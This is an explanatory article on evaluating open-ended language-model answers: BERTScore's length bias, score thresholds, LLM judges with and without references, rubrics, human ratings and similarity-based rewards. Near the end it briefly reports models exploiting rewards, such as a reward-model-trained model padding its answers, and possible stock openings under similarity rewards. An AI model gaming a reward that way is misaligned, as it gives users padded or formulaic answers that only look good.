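An effect size expresses a gap between scores in standard deviations, so that readers can compare gaps across metrics. To compare models A and B, take the difference between their scores on each question, $D_i = m_{iA} - m_{iB}$, and calculate

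$$d = \frac{\text{mean of the } D_i}{\text{standard deviation of the } D_i}.$$

Qwen2.5-7B had an average BERTScore precision of 86.70% and Llama-3.1-8B had 84.79%, a difference of 1.91 points. The reported effect size of 0.63 implies that the differences on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. If those differences follow a bell curve, Qwen scores higher on about 74% of questions, compared with 50% if the effect size were 0.

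The same calculation can compare real answers with shuffled, irrelevant ones. The cosine had an effect size of about 2, which means that the real answer scores higher about 98% of the time. For BERTScore precision, the effect size was about 0.8, or 79% of the time. However, the cosine hardly distinguished the five models, with a largest effect size between them below 0.1. BERTScore precision seemed to distinguish them better, and its largest effect size of 0.63 was the highest of any metric.

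Even a small difference can be clearly distinguished from zero with enough prompts. With 11,528 questions, an effect size of 0.09 is almost ten standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance level, a test needs roughly $(2.8/d)^2$ prompts, where $d$ is the effect size. That is about 20 prompts for an effect size of 0.63 and about 970 for 0.09, which is more than most researchers would want to write references for.

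### Why short answers came out ahead

The ranking by BERTScore precision turned out to be a ranking by length. The precision figures below are rescaled percentages.

| Model | Average words | Precision, real answers | Precision, shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.4 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 19.1 | 8.0 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 16.9 | 6.9 |
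| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 16.7 | 6.4 |

Precision averages over the candidate's words, and the Reddit replies were short, at 19 words on average. When asked for the least stressful job, Llama answered "Park Ranger" and explained why in 29 more words. If a reply said only "park ranger", Llama's answer would get a perfect score on its own, but the explanation would lower precision because it would have nothing to match.

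The shuffled answers are good evidence that the differences between the models' scores have little to do with quality. Qwen leads Llama by 10.4 points on real answers and still leads by about 7.6 points on shuffled ones, which answer the wrong question. F1 shows the same pattern. The paper puts the models 6 to 13 points above chance, but it compares all of them with one average chance level. Measured against its own shuffled answers, each model is about 8 or 9 points above chance, so the models barely differ.

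Krishnappa and colleagues controlled for length in a different way, with a regression:

1. They put the scores of all five models together, 57,640 in total, with the number of words in each answer.
2. They fitted a single straight line that predicts the score from the number of words.
3. They subtracted the predicted score from each actual score. What remains is called the residual.
4. They recalculated the effect sizes from the residuals.

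Suppose the line falls by 0.08 points per word (an invented figure). Llama's answers are 20.9 words longer than Qwen's, so length would predict a gap of 1.67 points. The actual gap is 1.91 points, so length would leave only 0.24 points unexplained.

| Metric | Largest effect size between models | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
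| MoverScore | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The researchers interpret the MoverScore result as a real difference between the models, independent of length, but it may not be a difference in quality. The gap between Qwen and Granite, the pair furthest apart, is 1.3 points for real answers and about 0.6 for shuffled ones, so nearly half of it doesn't depend on the questions. Qwen's style may be closer to that of Reddit users.

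The regression could also remove real differences between models. Length differed mainly between models, with two averaging 12 to 15 words and three averaging 27 to 33. If the two terse models were also the better ones, fitting a single line to all the answers would attribute their advantage to length. Fitting a separate line for each model would remove every difference between their averages, because each model's residuals would average zero. A better option is a regression with one slope for length and a separate constant for each model, which *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) applies to the scores of LLM judges. The slope comes from comparing longer and shorter answers by the same model, and the constants show how the models differ at equal length.

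BERTScore also gives short answers higher scores outside Reddit. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* found that BERTScore and ROUGE-L both fall as answers get longer. When the references are long, this trend can reverse.

More test questions don't solve this problem. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove a related point about methods that try to detect a model's wrong answers. Random mistakes in a metric's right-or-wrong labels add noise but favour no method, whereas the comparison is biased if both the metric and the detection method depend on length. In their tests, as in the earlier ones on hallucinations, answer length looked like a good detector under ROUGE but not under LLM judges. Similarly, the thousands of questions in RECOM made the ranking by precision very stable, but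 it still wasn't a ranking of quality.

### Whether the five models differ in quality

Cosine similarity's failure to separate the five models is a flaw only if the models differ in quality. They are all of similar size and may be about equally good, and RECOM has no human ratings or independent ranking that would show whether they are.

Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that the cosine hides differences because sentence-embedding models are trained to place texts on the same topic close together, so five answers on the right topic get nearly the same score. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against a model trained differently.

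Three LLM judges from different developers rated the answers to 1,000 of the questions from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for relevance to the question were 4.07 to 4.59 for real answers and about 1.2 for shuffled ones. Their averages for how well the answers reflected the Reddit replies were 2.85 to 3.20 for real answers and 1.11 to 1.18 for shuffled ones. On this second scale, the largest effect size between models was only 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the judge.

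The models' relevance scores were further apart, ranging from 0.40 to 0.57, but longer answers scored higher. BERTScore precision had ranked the shortest answers highest. Longer answers may score higher on relevance because an explanation makes them more complete, or the judges may just favour length. Human ratings could help settle which, but the researchers leave these to future work.

The judges separated the models only weakly, which fits the idea that the models are similar, but the judges could have missed the same differences as the metrics. Their high agreement with each other (0.85 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect) is only weak evidence against this, because the calculation included the shuffled answers, which are easy to recognize as irrelevant. A better test would use models that people have already found to be clearly different.

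### "Above 0.6 is very good"

Some papers interpret scores with fixed thresholds. Khan and Filkov, who chose a model for extracting advice from research papers, cite recent studies to say that a BERTScore above 0.6 indicates very good performance. They put the equivalent threshold at 0.4 for BLEU and ROUGE-L and 0.5 for METEOR, but add that no threshold is universally accepted.

With RoBERTa-large, the default model for English, almost any text gets a BERTScore above 0.6. The GitHub user dzf0023 (2023), in *Different hug_trans version cause different BertScore*, compared "aaaaaa" with "hello there" and got about 0.81. One of BERTScore's developers replied that this is reasonable, because two random sentences score about 0.83, and that rescaling changes the score to −0.13. In a forum post titled *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, another user got an F1 of 0.875 for "who are you" and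 "look at the dogs". This is higher than any model's average in RECOM, but the figures are not strictly comparable because RECOM used a different layer of RoBERTa-large.

Khan and Filkov used the embedding model BERT-base, which gives lower scores than RoBERTa-large. Their twelve combinations of model and prompt scored between 0.43 and 0.75, and only two passed 0.6. That threshold is therefore less absurd in their study, but it is still doubtful. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score* gives examples of unrelated phrases scored with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. "Hello world" scores 0.74 against "goodnight moon", which is above the threshold, and "general kenobi" scores 0.57 against "the sun is shining", which is just below it.

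Eight of Khan and Filkov's twelve combinations scored from 0.43 to 0.47. This could be roughly the chance level for their material, and shuffling the extracted advice would have shown whether it was. Their choice of model doesn't depend on the threshold, since the one they chose scored highest on all four metrics.

The thresholds for word overlap, by contrast, are too high for open-ended prompts. In RECOM, the models' average 4-gram BLEU scores were between 2.3% and 3.8%, far below the 40% threshold, even with the best of many replies as the reference. A researcher who applied both thresholds would rate these answers very good by BERTScore and poor by BLEU.

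Higher thresholds don't solve the problem. *YESciEval* (2025) describes BERTScores near 0.9 for answers to scientific questions as a high degree of semantic similarity. That may be right, but if the scores came from RoBERTa-large with a baseline of 0.83, rescaling would turn 0.9 into about 0.41. In an example from a post that accompanies the BERTScore software, rescaling lowers the average for a set of translations from 0.93 to 0.58.

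Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold for ROUGE-L also varied with the task and the length of the answers. They checked this against four people's judgements of each of 450 answers. Recall was less sensitive to the choice of threshold than F1, but a model can score well on recall by listing several different answers, only one of which needs to be correct.

### What to report

Researchers can measure a chance level without writing any new references. They shuffle the answers among the prompts and score them with the same program, settings and references as the unshuffled answers. Ideally, they do this separately for each model and print the results next to the real scores. The human benchmark described earlier, which scores people's answers against each other, is a second point of comparison. If the chance level is 0.84 and people score 0.87, a model's 0.86 is easier to interpret.

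The settings matter as much for BERTScore as for BLEU. Zhang and colleagues' software now supports about 130 embedding models, and they ask researchers to publish the line it prints, which lists the model, layer, software versions and whether it rescaled the score. The user who tried "aaaaaa" got 0.24 instead of 0.81 with a different version of a supporting program, and the developer could not reproduce the difference.

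Reports should also give the average length of each model's answers and of the references. Krishnappa and colleagues recommend adding length-adjusted scores when answers are more than twice as long as the references. That threshold would be too lenient for comparing models, because length produced most of the ranking in RECOM even though the longest answers averaged only 1.7 times the length of the references. They therefore recommend adjusted effect sizes for comparisons between models, whatever the answer length.

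Making the lengths similar from the start is simpler. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of summaries, kept only references of 95 to 105 words and told the models to write 100. A target should work better than an upper limit, since "under 50 words" produced average lengths from 12 to 33 words in RECOM. However, selecting references by length makes the test smaller, and fewer than 300 articles were left in each of the study's two collections.

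If lengths still differ, researchers can measure how length affects scores by asking the same model for answers of different lengths. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the effect from two models that answered the same cases under three prompts. It then adjusts every score to what it would be at a standard length, the median length of all ten models' ordinary answers. This avoids confusing a model's quality with its usual length, provided length affects the other models' scores in the same way.

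The same benchmark reports uncertainty as a confidence interval. A program draws cases at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original, and recalculates the result. It does this 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models on open-ended prompts, the program should draw each prompt together with both models' answers and recalculate the difference in scores each time. If the interval includes zero, the test has not shown that either model scores higher. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were chosen, so a narrow interval doesn't rule out that the metric is measuring answer length.

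## Other ways to use a reference, and ways to do without one

Researchers now use LLM judges more often than human raters. Yang and colleagues surveyed 3,334 papers on language generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 but in 46% of the 2025 papers. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

Only 16% of all the 2025 papers, or about a third of those that used a judge, checked the judge against people. In the papers that reported these comparisons, judges agreed fairly well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

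Yang and colleagues call the continued use of BLEU "metric inertia". They attribute it to older datasets that have a single reference, and to BLEU being fast and giving the same result every time. For open-ended tasks, they advise researchers to keep BLEU and ROUGE only as secondary baselines and to add a metric such as BERTScore. This is a reasonable role for BLEU, since reporting it allows comparison with older papers.

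### LLM judges without a reference

A reference-free judge receives the prompt and one or two responses. *TrustJudge* (2025) prints a typical instruction for comparing two. The model is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the responses, and to explain its choice briefly before naming a winner or a tie. This method takes the least work for prompts that have no references, because nobody has to write an answer.

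Telling a model to ignore something doesn't guarantee that it will. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the instruction, a preference for answers in one position, and gaps in knowledge among the known errors of model judges. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because researchers can run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

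Gaps in a judge model's knowledge are harder to fix. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 corrected questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing test. Experts and the researchers then marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. A judge model received one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table shows its agreement with the human graders (kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

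| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged responses well when it could answer the question itself and poorly when it couldn't. Having it write its own reference first made the poor judgments worse, because it then compared the responses with its own wrong answer. Newer models can answer more questions than GPT-4o could, but researchers also test them on harder ones.

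Language model judges can also be unreliable on specialist and literary texts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a language model's grades for answers in a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grades, and GPT-5.2 marked many of the best solutions in literary translation as errors. So even without references, people still have to rate a sample of responses to check whether the judge is reliable on this kind of prompt.

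### Judges with a reference

Researchers can show the judge a reference answer as well. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the procedure as

$$v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c),$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reference, $c$ the candidate and $v$ the verdict. Unlike BLEU or BERTScore, this method takes the question into account, and the judge can recognise a correct answer in quite different words. Yim and colleagues' medical judges also agreed better with experts when they had a reference.

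The last column of the table shows how much a reference can help with questions the judge can't answer. Some of this gain was built into the test, though, because the human graders had the same references and were told to treat them as correct. Krumdick and colleagues also chose questions with unambiguous answers, so we can learn little from their results about judging condolences.

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks. They took 438 prompts with human answers, mostly from No Robots, and paired responses from 32 models with those of one strong model. Four people compared each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the human answer. The table shows how often each method, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, agreed with the majority of three of the four. The last column shows how often the fourth person agreed with that majority. Random choices agreed 48% of the time.

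| Task | ROUGE | Judge alone | Judge with human answer | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Open questions | 57.3% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| Writing new text | 58.0% | 64.1% | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Questions about a given text | 70.3% | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| All 11 tasks | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 67.0% |

Over all tasks, the human answers improved this judge by only 1.7 percentage points. GPT-4 gained 3.2 points, the most of the four judges, and the smallest Llama model got worse. The references helped most when the answer was in a given text. For brainstorming, where one person's ideas are a poor guide to whether someone else's are good, the Llama judge did better without references. The gain for writing new text is doubtful, because both versions of GPT-4 got slightly worse at judging it when they had the human answer.

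Lyu and colleagues also combined the best method for each task and report 69.4% for the combination, higher than the agreement among people. But they chose the methods using the same ratings, so this figure is probably too high.

The wording of the instruction affects how much a reference helps. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets, with GPT-4o writing references for most of the prompts. With a standard instruction and no reference, the judges matched people's choices 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference raised this to 74.0%, and adding a reference with detailed instructions on how to use it raised this to 79.1%. Part of the improvement came from better wording in general, since the researchers' own instruction without a reference reached 73.7%. Weak judges gained most. Mistral-7B went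 from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

These instructions tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This deters padding, but it would also penalize an answer about autumn leaves that correctly adds the effect of shorter days. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, handles this better by telling judges to credit legally sound departures from the model solution. It also has judges grade the solution to a different case, which gives a chance level for their scores.

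A judge with a reference can be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, but people accepted 72% of the answers and the judge accepted 62%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was correct but lacked detail.

### Does a person have to write the reference?

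The evidence suggests that a person has to check the reference but doesn't always have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared five kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and averaged the results over their judges.

| Reference | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
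| None | 0.46 |
| Human answer with an error added | 0.21 |

A checked reference from GPT-4o did nearly as well as a human one, but a reference with an error was far worse than none. The researchers checked the 40 GPT-4 references in the existing test and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through faulty reasoning.

Human references may still be better for open-ended prompts. Lyu and colleagues found that all four of their judges agreed better with people when a person wrote the reference than when GPT-4 Turbo did. ROUGE and embeddings agreed better with people when GPT-4 Turbo wrote it, probably because models' answers resemble each other in style. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that a judge model favours its own responses more when it uses its own answers as references.

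Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each question and its answer, while the earlier cost estimate assumed 15 minutes per answer.

### Rubrics

Instead of writing a reference answer, an expert can write a rubric, which lists what a response to the prompt should contain and gives each item a number of points. A judge decides whether the response meets each item, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) works this way, with rubrics written by doctors, and similar tests now exist for law and finance.

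For the question about autumn leaves, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining that the green pigment disappears, 3 for saying that yellow pigments then show through, and 2 for naming shorter days or cold as the trigger. It might also subtract 5 for a false statement. The true answer from the earlier example ("Shorter days and cool nights prompt the tree to stop making its green pigment") gets 7 of 10 points. The false answer about melanin, which BLEU ranked higher, earns 3 points for the yellow pigments and loses 5, ending at −2.

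The writer has to think of the criteria in advance. The blogger theagenticanalyst points out in *finance ai benchmarks are misleading* that a correct observation earns nothing if it isn't on the list, and that a right answer loses marks if the list is wrong. The rubric above, for example, would give an answer no credit for explaining how the tree recovers nutrients from its leaves. A single reference has the same weakness, but it is milder in a rubric because a rubric can accept any wording and can leave optional content out of the maximum score.

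A rubric can take as much work to write as an answer. The rubrics of the financial AI company Rogo have 17 items per question on average and 15,656 in total, with weights from 1 to 10. Each item covers retrieving a figure, choosing a definition or doing a calculation, so a model can get credit for finding the right document even if its arithmetic is wrong. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire propose having a program mark where responses already contain the criteria people have written, so that people have less to read.

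The judge that applies the rubric also needs checking. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, three legal experts graded responses to at least 10% of the questions in each area. The researchers then compared three judge models and chose the one whose scores correlated best with the experts'.

Rubrics suit prompts where experts can agree on what belongs in a good answer. For the grieving dog owner, "expresses sympathy" and "does not criticise the person" are easy to check, but a stock phrase meets both criteria. "Shows understanding" is closer to what matters, but it is the kind of criterion Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed on least. A rubric for the lighthouse poem can cover its form and topic, but it can hardly cover whether the poem is good.

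### Asking people directly

People can also compare responses directly without a reference or a rubric, as Zhou and colleagues' crowd workers did. According to the survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), human evaluation is more flexible and accurate than automatic metrics but slow, expensive and impossible to reproduce exactly, so most researchers use it on only a small part of their test.

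In Lyu and colleagues' study, each comparison took a person three minutes on average, and the pay was $16 an hour. Collecting four opinions on each of the 1,752 pairs therefore took about 350 hours and cost roughly $5,600.

Human raters also disagree with each other. One person's choice matched the majority of the other three only 67% of the time, and 63% for brainstorming. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, experts scored 300 product ideas. They disagreed substantially on the exact scores but agreed more on a coarse selection. Asking raters which of two replies is more comforting may therefore work better than asking them to score each on a ten-point scale. Researchers only have to write clear instructions for the raters.

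### References as a training signal

References can also help to train a model. In the method that most of these studies use, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. What counts is each answer's reward compared with the others,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation for all the answers to that prompt. The reward often comes from a reward model, a language model that other researchers have trained on people's preferences and that needs no reference.

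Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU as the reward instead. They first tested, on about 900 pairs of responses, how often BLEU picked the one that users of a chatbot website had preferred. With references from five language models, BLEU matched the users' choice 74.2% of the time. Two reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%, and always choosing the longer response reached 65.1%.

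They then trained three models on 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Most of these prompts were for writing tasks. The references came from an existing collection, and the larger pool had roughly equal numbers of human-written and model-written answers. The table gives average scores on four tests graded by an LLM judge. "Imitation" means training the model directly to reproduce the references.

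| Model | Before | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the reward model each time and beat it once. The larger Qwen model scored only 35.3 with random rewards, so BLEU must have carried information about quality. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. The second rater therefore preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of pairs, and may have preferred the BLEU-trained model's less often, because the 52.5% includes ties.

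### PrefBERT and the quality of the references

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, got much worse results from similarity. Their alternative, PrefBERT, is a small model that takes the reference and the candidate together as input and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. Its design resembles BLEURT's, but they trained it on about 19,000 rated long answers instead of translations. Like BLEU, it doesn't take the prompt as input.

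The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on questions from Reddit and two collections of general instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers to the test prompts from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 of those prompts.

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.27 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 3.37 | 3.20 | 182 |
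| BERTScore as reward | 3.49 | 3.18 | 180 |
| PrefBERT as reward | 3.98 | 3.55 | 258 |
| Reward model, no reference | 3.99 | 2.52 | 710 |
| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 2.07 | 146 |

(The human ratings here are plain averages over the three collections. The paper gives PrefBERT an overall 3.36, which can't be right because its rating was at least 3.5 on each collection.)

Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore made the model slightly worse, while training with PrefBERT improved it. Training with the reward model that uses no reference made the model write very long answers. GPT-4, the LLM judge, rated these answers highest in the table even though its instructions mentioned conciseness, so a researcher relying on it alone would have chosen this model. People rated the same answers below the untrained model's.

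The quality of the references probably explains much of the difference from BLEUBERI. Li and colleagues' references included casual Reddit answers and the output of an old OpenAI model. Shi and colleagues used references from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, and rewarding similarity to them again helped. After training to imitate these references, Llama-3-8B scored 53.9 on AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares answers with GPT-4's. Further training raised this to 56.4 with ROUGE as the reward and 58.8 with BERTScore. Using the model itself as the judge worked better than either metric, reaching 73.1 with the same references and 67.5 without them.

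### How this fits with the weak correlations

BLEU's 74.2% agreement with chatbot users is far better than its results on conversations and stories, but the comparison was easier. The references came partly from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were probably better than most of the models that wrote the responses, so the better response would often be the one closer to the reference. When Chang and colleagues took their references from a very weak model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the agreement from simply choosing the longer response. Many chatbot prompts also ask for a fact or a particular format, and matching words can detect both.

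Training also requires less of a metric than grading does. It compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, and random errors partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, as they do when researchers average scores for whole systems. A reward can therefore improve a model even if it is often wrong about single answers. Consistent errors, such as higher scores for a certain length or for stock phrases, don't cancel out, and training amplifies them.

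### Learning to imitate the reference

A model trained with a similarity reward learns the habits and mistakes of its references as well as their strengths. Direct imitation has the same risk. Li and colleagues' imitation model sometimes replied "I don't know" or avoided the question. They attribute this partly to the casual and sometimes incorrect answers in the Reddit data.

Chang and colleagues found no loss on creative tasks from training with BLEU instead of the reward model. An LLM judge gave the larger Qwen model 66.7 after training with BLEU and 67.2 after training with the reward model. But the test used one answer per prompt, so it couldn't show whether the model had begun to write nearly the same poem every time. Shi and colleagues found that, for one of their two models, references helped less with creative tasks than with coding and mathematics.

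Training on similarity to references could be harmful for comforting replies. If most references begin with "I'm so sorry for your loss", a model can earn a good reward by opening every reply that way, whatever the person has said. BLEU would rise as well, as it did for Mistral on EmpatheticDialogues. Researchers who train with a similarity metric therefore need to test the model another way, ideally with people.

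### Choosing a method

| Prompt | What a reference can establish | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to translate | The meaning to convey | Reference-based metric, for comparing whole systems |
| Question with a short factual answer | The correct fact | LLM judge with a checked reference |
| "Why do leaves change colour?" | Some of the facts a good answer may contain | Rubric, or a judge told to accept other correct content |
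| Medical or legal question | The diagnosis or legal conclusion | Expert rubric or reference, with experts checking the judge |
| "My dog died yesterday and I can't stop crying" | One acceptable way to respond | Comparison by people, ideally some who have lost a pet |
| "Write a short poem about a lighthouse" | One example of a good poem | Comparison by several readers |
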